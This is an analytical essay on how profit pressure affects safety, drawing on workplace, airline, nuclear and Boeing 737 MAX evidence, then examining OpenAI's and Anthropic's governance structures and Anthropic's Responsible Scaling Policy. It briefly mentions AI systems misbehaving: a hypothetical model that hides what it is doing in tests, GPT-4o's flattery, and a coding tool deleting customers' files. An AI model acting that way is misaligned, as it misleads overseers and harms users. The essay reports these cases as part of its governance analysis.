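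People outside the company may suffer too. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study that found American companies close to analysts' earnings forecasts released 15% more toxins than companies that missed or beat theirs by a wide margin. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety with investors. A company may behave better when outsiders are watching it, but worse when it is slightly short of a target.

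Alphabet and Meta have had such targets for years, and Anthropic has them now that its shares trade publicly. A two-month delay to a model can push its first sales into the next quarter, which might be enough to make the company miss a forecast.

### Shortage of cash

A company can also neglect safety because it has no money to spare. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used a government survey of injuries at 25,380 American workplaces, belonging to 2,251 companies, from 2002 to 2009. It compared each workplace with itself in other years. When the parent company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a fairly typical variation, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher. Earlier studies estimated that an OSHA inspection ending in a fine reduces injuries by a smaller percentage than this.

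Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table shows the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax cut on foreign profits brought home | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Assumes companies could spend all those profits at home |
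| Debts that fell due during the 2008 financial crisis | 11.9% more with less cash | The affected workplaces already differed from the others |
| Oil price changes, at oil companies' other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

None of these is convincing alone. Together they are fairly strong evidence, because any other explanation would have to work for all three.

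Each injury also seems to lower a company's value, by about $99,000 according to Cohn and Wardlaw, who warn readers to treat the figure with caution. If it is even roughly right, some companies skipped safety measures that would have paid for themselves. This weakens the argument that safety is good business, since a company that needs cash this year may not be able to wait for the return.

#### Airlines

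Airlines would seem to have more to lose, because passengers can avoid one that crashes. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her model is

expected accidents = departures × exp(β × last year's profit margin + other factors)

The other factors include the length of flights and the general improvement in safety over time. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident lowers profits in the year it happens. She estimated β at −0.969, so an airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points would have about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect was larger when she compared each airline only with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that some managers are simply good at both profit and safety.

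That figure is an average, and the estimates differ by airline size. For the smallest airlines in the sample, the same rise in profit went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while for the largest there was no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may police them more tightly. The study's main weakness is that accidents are rare. The basic estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the accident data can't firmly establish that small and large airlines differ.

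Less serious incidents provided more data but were harder to interpret. Small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer incidents when they were more profitable, while large ones reported more. A careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one, so a low count does not necessarily mean an airline is safer.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their profits were either well above or well below their goals. For each 10% that an airline's results differed from its goal in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This fits Caskey and Ozel's results better than Rose's, because it suggests that managers take the most risk when a target is just within reach.

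### Nuclear plants under new owners

Around 2001, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved, and some policymakers feared they would cut spending on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at reactors that got new owners with changes at reactors that the utilities kept. Malfunctions, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors with new owners, according to Hausman's 2014 summary for a London School of Economics blog. Earlier research had found that the new owners also got substantially more electricity out of their reactors.

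Her explanation is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when the plant stops. A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour would take in $960,000 a day. If stopping saved only $10 a megawatt-hour, the owner would lose $720,000 a day during a shutdown, or about $43 million over two months, before paying for repairs. Maintenance that prevents such a shutdown is therefore a good investment. A utility whose prices were based on its costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

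The improvement may not be real, though. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and it was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The safer conclusion is only that the sales did no visible damage.

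Hausman emphasizes that even this depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs. Because the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, she had to assume that plants with fewer small malfunctions are also less likely to have one.

### When profit and safety agree

The new nuclear owners had a stronger profit motive than the utilities, so the profit motive alone doesn't make companies careless. Three differences between the industries probably explain much of the contrast.

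| Industry | Does an accident stop revenue? | Does a regulator inspect? | Is the harm quickly traced to its cause? | Safety under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes, if the plant shuts down | Yes, and it can close a plant | Malfunctions, yes | No visible decline |
| Largest airlines | Partly | Yes, perhaps most closely | Usually | No clear change |
| Smaller airlines | Partly | Yes, perhaps less closely | Usually | More accidents |
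| Factories and other workplaces | Rarely | Occasionally | Injuries are visible, but their causes often aren't | More injuries |

These conditions depend on one another. A malfunction is expensive for a nuclear plant partly because a regulator can keep the plant closed, and the regulator can act because malfunctions are visible. A factory worker's sprained back is also visible, but it is hard to show that the injury happened because the company canceled a training course months earlier.

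The table's explanation was made after the fact, and the industries differ in many other ways. The better evidence comes from within the studies, where the link between profit pressure and injuries was weaker when unions, insurers or government customers made injuries more costly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had a regulator and strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, yet two of its 737 MAX planes crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which investigators gathered about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so it is not neutral, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own records.

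Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, whose new A320neo threatened Boeing's sales. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors the committee identified. Boeing chose to put larger engines on a design from the 1960s, which made the plane less stable in some situations. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane carried two.

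Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to fly the plane without sending their pilots to a flight simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the MAX and older 737s. Telling pilots more about MCAS could have led to a demand for more training, and Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

The FAA let Boeing employees do part of its checking, and some of them failed to pass on safety concerns, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, which the House committee took as proof that the rules were inadequate.

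The day before the first MAX crash, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to switch off the power to the controls that MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain recorded several fault messages but not this remedy. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators grounded the MAX only after an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019.

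The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Caution would have been far more profitable, but the cost of a delay was certain and immediate, while Boeing's managers believed a crash was unlikely. The threat of lost revenue makes a company careful only if the people in charge see the danger in time.

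One case can't prove that competition caused the crashes. Other manufacturers have worked under similar pressure without such a disaster, and investigators also raised questions about maintenance and pilot training.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, but most of this was compensation. The criminal fine was $244 million, less than Boeing's average daily revenue in 2018. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight, and found that the FAA's supervision had been ineffective.

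This time, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737s a month and kept the limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42. Boeing receives much of a plane's price on delivery, so the limit held back revenue for as long as the FAA was dissatisfied. That made it much more like shutting down a nuclear plant than like a fine. The criminal case ended more leniently. Prosecutors concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement, but they later made a new deal that required Boeing to pay or invest $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

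### How AI developers compare

AI developers face different financial pressures. Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on cash shortages apply best to OpenAI, which has large losses, while Caskey and Ozel's findings on forecasts apply better to the listed companies.

An AI accident often doesn't interrupt the developer's revenue. A server failure stops sales at once, as an outage does at a power plant, but a model can give one person dangerous advice while it continues to serve everyone else. OpenAI kept its users after the GPT-4o flattery episode. A catastrophe might lead governments to shut down every developer, which gives the whole industry a reason to prevent one, but the company that caused it would bear only part of the loss.

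Inspection of frontier AI models is weaker still, since developers don't need approval from any American agency before releasing one, and the White House accord is voluntary. The European Union could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2026. Developers mostly test their own models, as Boeing's employees tested its planes for the FAA, but no agency has to sign off on the results.

Some harms are easier to trace than others. OpenAI soon noticed GPT-4o's flattery, and business customers can quickly find out that a coding tool has deleted their files. But investigators might never learn that a criminal had used a particular model to plan an attack, especially if the criminal ran it on a private computer. So the conditions hold better for everyday failures that annoy paying customers than for the harms that developers describe as catastrophic.

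There has been no AI catastrophe, so researchers cannot calculate a rate from past cases as they can for accidents in other industries. Rose had roughly 980 airline accidents to study, about 120 of them fatal, and still could not say for certain whether small airlines responded differently from large ones to pressure on profits. Suppose developers had released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release carried a 10% risk, there would still be about a 4% chance of a clean record (0.9^30). If each carried a 1% risk, the chance would be 74%, so the clean record would be almost no evidence against a risk of that size. Newer models are also more capable, so the safety of older ones may not carry over.

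Developers can count smaller failures, as Hausman did with reactors, but these may be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on cost-cutting. A panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, later found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. A company can prevent falls without preventing explosions, because they have different causes. An AI developer could likewise reduce its models' everyday errors each year without making them any less useful to someone building a weapon.

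## Can a company's legal structure protect its safety mission?

American nuclear plants had a regulator that could close them, but AI developers in the United States have no equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to create an internal substitute by giving some control to people who are supposed to care more about the mission than the share price. Both are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), but that status alone protects the mission less than the name suggests.

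### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Suppose a developer's directors delay a model by two months because it might help someone build a weapon, and the company loses $3 billion in sales. Even in an ordinary company, they could probably defend the delay. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, and the directors could argue that an accident would have cost shareholders more. They would be in legal trouble only if they admitted that the delay would never pay off for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can admit this, because the law requires them to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people and the company's public purpose.

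Suppose the same directors skip the tests and launch on time. They can say that they considered the danger to the public and judged that the shareholders' interests outweighed it. The law in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Both the delay and the launch would usually meet this standard, so the law allows directors to put safety first but rarely requires it.

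Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's status as a public benefit corporation legally allows its directors to balance public interests against profit, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against other interests. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue the company for the injury, but can't sue its directors for neglecting humanity's interests. To sue the directors of a listed company, shareholders need to own at least 2% of it or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so thousands of investors could probably qualify. But they would be suing to make their own company earn less, and most people buy shares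 to make money.

A Delaware PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but it doesn't have to use an outside standard or an auditor. Anthropic promises to publish a report every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. Readers still have to rely largely on Anthropic's word, because it chose the goals and assessed itself, although the trust that elects most of its board adds a commentary at the end.

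PBC status is also easy to give up. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop it with a simple majority of shareholder votes unless its charter requires more. A company that wants lasting protection has to decide who controls those votes and who picks the directors.

### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI was a plain nonprofit from 2015 to 2019. It had no shareholders, and its directors' duty was to its charitable purpose. But it couldn't offer investors a return or give employees equity, and donations fell far short of what it wanted to spend on computing power.

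In 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with capped profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. The caps were meant to limit how much anyone could gain from recklessness, although the first investors could still gain a great deal. This structure was in place in November 2023, when the board used its undisputed legal power to dismiss Altman and had to take him back within days.

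In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the nonprofit would own shares but give up control. Former employees and other critics objected. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The conversion also removed the caps on investors' returns.

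The OpenAI Foundation kept its power over the board but gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. If OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable, roughly a quarter of the gain will now belong to the Foundation, which will also get extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

The new stake also gives the Foundation something to lose. It was worth about $130 billion at the time, so a 5% fall in OpenAI's value after a delayed launch would have cost the Foundation $6.5 billion that it planned to give away. Its directors wouldn't lose the money personally. But a board that funds medical research, for example, may find it hard to justify giving up that much research to avoid a risk too small to measure.

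#### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, and these two could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Instead they negotiated conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model has met OpenAI's own thresholds.
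- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. He may attend the PBC's board meetings and see its safety information.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is stronger than anything in ordinary PBC law because it tells directors not to balance interests on safety questions. If a two-month delay is a safety question, the directors are not supposed to consider the $3 billion at all. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction. They must balance all three interests, according to the registration statement the company filed before its listing.

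Much depends on who decides what counts as a safety question. Management could present a cut in testing from two months to two weeks as a scheduling matter. At first, the people overseeing the company were also largely the people running it, since every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The attorneys general required at least one more director who served only the Foundation, but gave OpenAI a year to find one.

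The conditions can also change. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement would make little difference, because the Foundation still has a veto and a mandate to focus on safety. He was more worried about a stock market listing. If OpenAI's structure prevented a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Both are elected, and their successors may take a different view. Still, OpenAI would have to ask officials outside the company, while few other developers would need to ask any outsider before weakening their own safeguards.

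#### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued to enforce its original purpose. He argued that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. In May 2026, an Oakland jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

OpenAI changed in stages over ten years, and each stage seemed like a small change from the last. A donor who sues at the first stage has little harm to point to, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may have missed the deadline for suing. Few people besides donors and attorneys general could sue at all. Musk also ran a competitor, xAI, which gave him a commercial reason to sue and made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

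### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic gave the job of guarding its mission to outsiders without shares in the company. It has five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains most of them:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
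| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share keeps 50.1% of the votes no matter how many shares Anthropic sells or how many of their own the founders give away. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share expires once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any shareholder vote.

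Under the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust's right to elect its four directors has no expiry date. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so the founders and the trust between them choose the entire board.

The trust has a majority, with four of the seven seats, but one of those four needs additional approval, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The trust can therefore fill only three seats entirely by itself.

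The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. This may matter when the trustees have to judge whether a worrying test result justifies a delay, because they would have to rely on experts, many of whom work for Anthropic.

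The existing trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint a new trustee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Daniela Amodei sits on that committee under a stock exchange exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means a founder learns who is about to join the body that oversees the company.

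The trustees also have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the filing cited by Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. This may refer to Anthropic's safety policy, which requires the trust to approve certain risk reports. Otherwise, the trust's influence comes from choosing and advising directors.

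Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but Anthropic's suppliers have no vote on most matters. This removes one of the two ways "superstakeholders" could influence a safety decision. The other is through contracts, which Zinner notes determine when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used such a contract to apply pressure.

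### Who can end the trust

Accounts differ on how Anthropic's trust could be ended, largely because they describe different versions of it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes a safeguard for investors. A large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. The article presents the arrangement as a modest experiment.

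Three years later, just before the listing, a blogger who writes as loops looked for this power in Anthropic's charter and didn't find it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the charter let the trust's share become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its share filing in October. The final prospectus keeps the trust and its four seats, but investors no longer seem to have the power to overrule it. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together. The employees would presumably use their Class E shares, which have no other obvious purpose.

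If that reading is right, outside investors can't remove the trust by themselves, which is an improvement on the 2023 design. But the founders and employees own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's employees have shown how staff with shares can respond when a board threatens the value of their company. Anthropic has, in effect, given its superstakeholders a formal vote. One could also see the vote as a sensible check, because many people joined Anthropic out of worry about AI, and the founders would have to persuade them before removing the trust.

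Once the founders' share expires, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors each year, which would slow a takeover. If someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to KSL. The mission would then have little protection beyond ordinary public benefit corporation law.

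### A dispute over a two-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. In tests, the model occasionally hides what it is doing, and the safety team asks for two more months to find out why. Customers are expecting the model, and analysts have included its sales in their forecasts.

1. **Management decides first.** Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, according to Sharma. If Dario Amodei wants the delay, he gets it. Public shareholders don't have the votes to remove him, and PBC law protects the decision. The remaining steps matter only if he wants to launch.

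2. **The board can overrule him.** The four directors whom the trust elects could outvote the other three, order the delay and, if necessary, replace the chief executive. But they would need all four votes. In early October, loops found one of the four seats empty, and the charter of the time let the chief executive break ties. A board split three against three would have let Amodei launch.

3. **The trust can replace directors.** If one of its four directors sided with management, the trust could remove that person. Finding a successor takes time, though. A director whom the trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and five months later the trust had not filled the seat. In this dispute, the model would have been on sale since the first weeks of the search.

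4. **The founders can turn to the employees.** They can't dismiss the trust's directors through the general vote. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could overrule the trust if the employees agreed. If the founders disagreed among themselves, their share of any general vote would follow the Class A shareholders, who may care more about the quarter's sales.

5. **Somebody could go to court.** The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can each sue to enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders need 10% of the relevant voting power, must have held it for a year, and must keep it until the case ends.

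That 10% is worth more than $80 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The fund, Amazon and Google together own about a third of these as shares without ordinary votes, and other partners own some too. Ten percent of the remainder is roughly a billion shares, nearly as many as Anthropic sold in the entire listing. An investor who first bought in November 2026 could not sue before November 2027.

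So a chief executive who wants to delay a launch will almost certainly get their way, and one who wants to go ahead probably will too, unless all four of the trust's directors are in place and united. The trust is better suited to stopping a pattern of reckless launches than to stopping a single one. A chief executive who kept ignoring safety staff would probably face a less friendly board within a year or so, and knowing this might make them more careful from the start. But this would not help if the first reckless launch caused a catastrophe.

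Sharma argues that authority to pause is of little use unless the company has budgeted for a pause, and suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Anthropic would pass this test today, because it could pay its bills through the delay even if the new model earned nothing. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $17 billion in an average 90 days. Its sale of shares left it with about $117 billion.

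At OpenAI, the same dispute could end much sooner. The Safety and Security Committee could halt the release without recruiting a new director or waiting for the board, and the PBC's directors would have no legal basis for objecting to the lost sales. On paper, this is the better design for stopping a single dangerous model. But the committee can't stop staff from leaving, a weakness that the 2023 board discovered and that Anthropic's trust shares.

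### Guardians who go too far

Most critics worry that mission guardians will be too weak. Fried and Reiter's name for the opposite danger is "Ben & Jerry's risk".

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to the unusual condition that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. The board's members would choose their own successors, so Unilever could not simply replace them. This caused little trouble for two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling in both Israel and the territories, and the board sued Unilever to stop the sale. They settled that year, but the board sued again in 2024, accusing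 Unilever of silencing it over Gaza.

People disagree strongly about whether the board was right, but Unilever's managers almost certainly did not foresee this dispute when they signed the agreement in 2000. Fried told Fortune, "The world's going to change. That's what happened at Ben & Jerry's."

Like the Ben & Jerry's board, Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and lose no money if the company does badly. Their mission is even vaguer, since almost any decision could be said to serve or harm "the long-term benefit of humanity". In ten years, trustees not yet chosen might appoint directors who refuse all military customers, or who stop training new models while rivals continue. Stopping training could give the lead to a less careful developer, which Anthropic says it exists to prevent.

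Investors who feared this would pay less for the shares, leaving the company less to spend, including on safety. There is little sign of such a discount so far. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, about 7% above their offer price, according to Zinner. Buyers may have trusted the trustees, or assumed that the founders would restrain them.

The obvious remedy is to let somebody dismiss or overrule the guardians. But guardians matter only when they do something that powerful people dislike, and that is when those people would want to use this power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about an earlier form of the trust, adds that the power could deter trustees even if nobody ever used it.

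A made-up example shows how. Suppose the trustees think that replacing a director would do 10 units of good. If the founders and employees overruled them, they would lose all their future influence, which they value at 30 units. With a probability *p* of being overruled, they should act only if

10 × (1 − *p*) > 30 × *p*

which means only if *p* is below 25%. Faced with a 30% chance of being overruled, they would do nothing. Outsiders would see a trust that had never clashed with the company and might conclude that all was well. The more the trustees value their influence, the less willing they are to use it, so a trust that is saving itself for a real emergency can look the same as one that has given up.

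How worrying Ben & Jerry's risk is depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. If guardians are too cautious, shareholders lose money, at most the full value of the company. If guardians are too lax about a model that could cause a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on other people and is not limited to the company's value. That is a reason to accept some excess caution about dangerous models. It is a much weaker reason to let guardians decide which countries may buy a product, because extra caution there does not prevent a comparable disaster.

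The two concerns are easier to reconcile if guardians have strong power over a narrow question. They might be able to halt a release immediately, while a large majority of shareholders could end the halt after six months. Guardians could then delay a release in an emergency but couldn't run the company for a decade against everyone's wishes. OpenAI's safety committee has a fairly similar power, though its halts have no time limit. Anthropic's trustees have almost the reverse, with an open-ended power to choose most of the directors but, in most cases, no power to stop a launch.

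### Control without a safety mandate

Anthropic's founders' share is unusual mainly in its form. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg quotes. These structures usually let founders sell stock without losing control.

Alphabet and Meta are the main examples of founder control among AI developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Any of these founders could support a long delay to a dangerous model without fear of losing a shareholder vote. Zuckerberg has already used this freedom to keep funding Meta's virtual reality division, which has lost more than $60 billion since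 2020. Investors who opposed the spending could do little except sell their shares.

Founder control can protect a costly decision for years, whether or not that decision favors safety. Neither company has a safety mandate in its charter, a trust that elects directors or an attorney general who reads its safety plans. If Zuckerberg decided to release a model against his staff's advice, no one inside the company would have the legal power to stop him.

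After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Google DeepMind can still delay a model, but only because Google allows it to.

At Anthropic, too, the founders' vote does much to keep investors from controlling the company. Unlike Meta, Anthropic also has a trust, but outsiders can't tell how much protection it adds while the founders and trustees agree.

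xAI went the other way. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024 it had given up the status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. xAI made no announcement, and the change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

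## Can a written safety policy bind a company when keeping it is costly?

A company's legal structure determines who can stop a launch, and frontier developers try to specify when they should in safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest of these frameworks and the best test of whether a written policy can constrain a company, because it once contained a promise to pause that Anthropic has since removed.

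### Deciding before the launch

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and a two-month delay would cost it $3 billion. Tests suggest the model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the results are unclear. If the managers have to decide now how much risk to accept, they know how much money each answer will cost. A safety framework moves that decision to an earlier date, when no particular launch depends on it. Anthropic (2026) calls this a conditional, or if-then, commitment, in which the company must have certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing.

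Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the policy's rewrite in 2026, worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
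2. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.
3. Crossing the threshold required specific safeguards. For this one, Anthropic needed strong protection against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals, terrorists and other groups without a state behind them.
4. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that were equally reassuring. Otherwise it had to withdraw the model. It also had to pause the training of equally or more capable models until its security was good enough.

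The second step, which counts an unclear result against the launch, matters most when a company is under pressure to launch. Without this rule, the company can treat a lack of proof that a model is dangerous as permission to sell it.

### The promise to pause

In the first version of the RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), or that showed early signs of being able to act on their own. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. In *Responsible Capability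 Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this promise perhaps the RSP's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic explained that it would ignore other companies' language models when it measured how much danger its own models added, to avoid a race to the bottom. The policy allowed one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

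Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 made the exception much wider by no longer requiring an emergency. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The new exception was easy to miss because it was in a footnote to a paragraph about amending the policy.

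Anthropic also loosened some details of its policy as ASL-3 came closer. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop an employee with privileged technical access from stealing a model. It began using ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. This is plausible, but when a company relaxes a requirement just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the requirement was mistaken or because it was burdensome.

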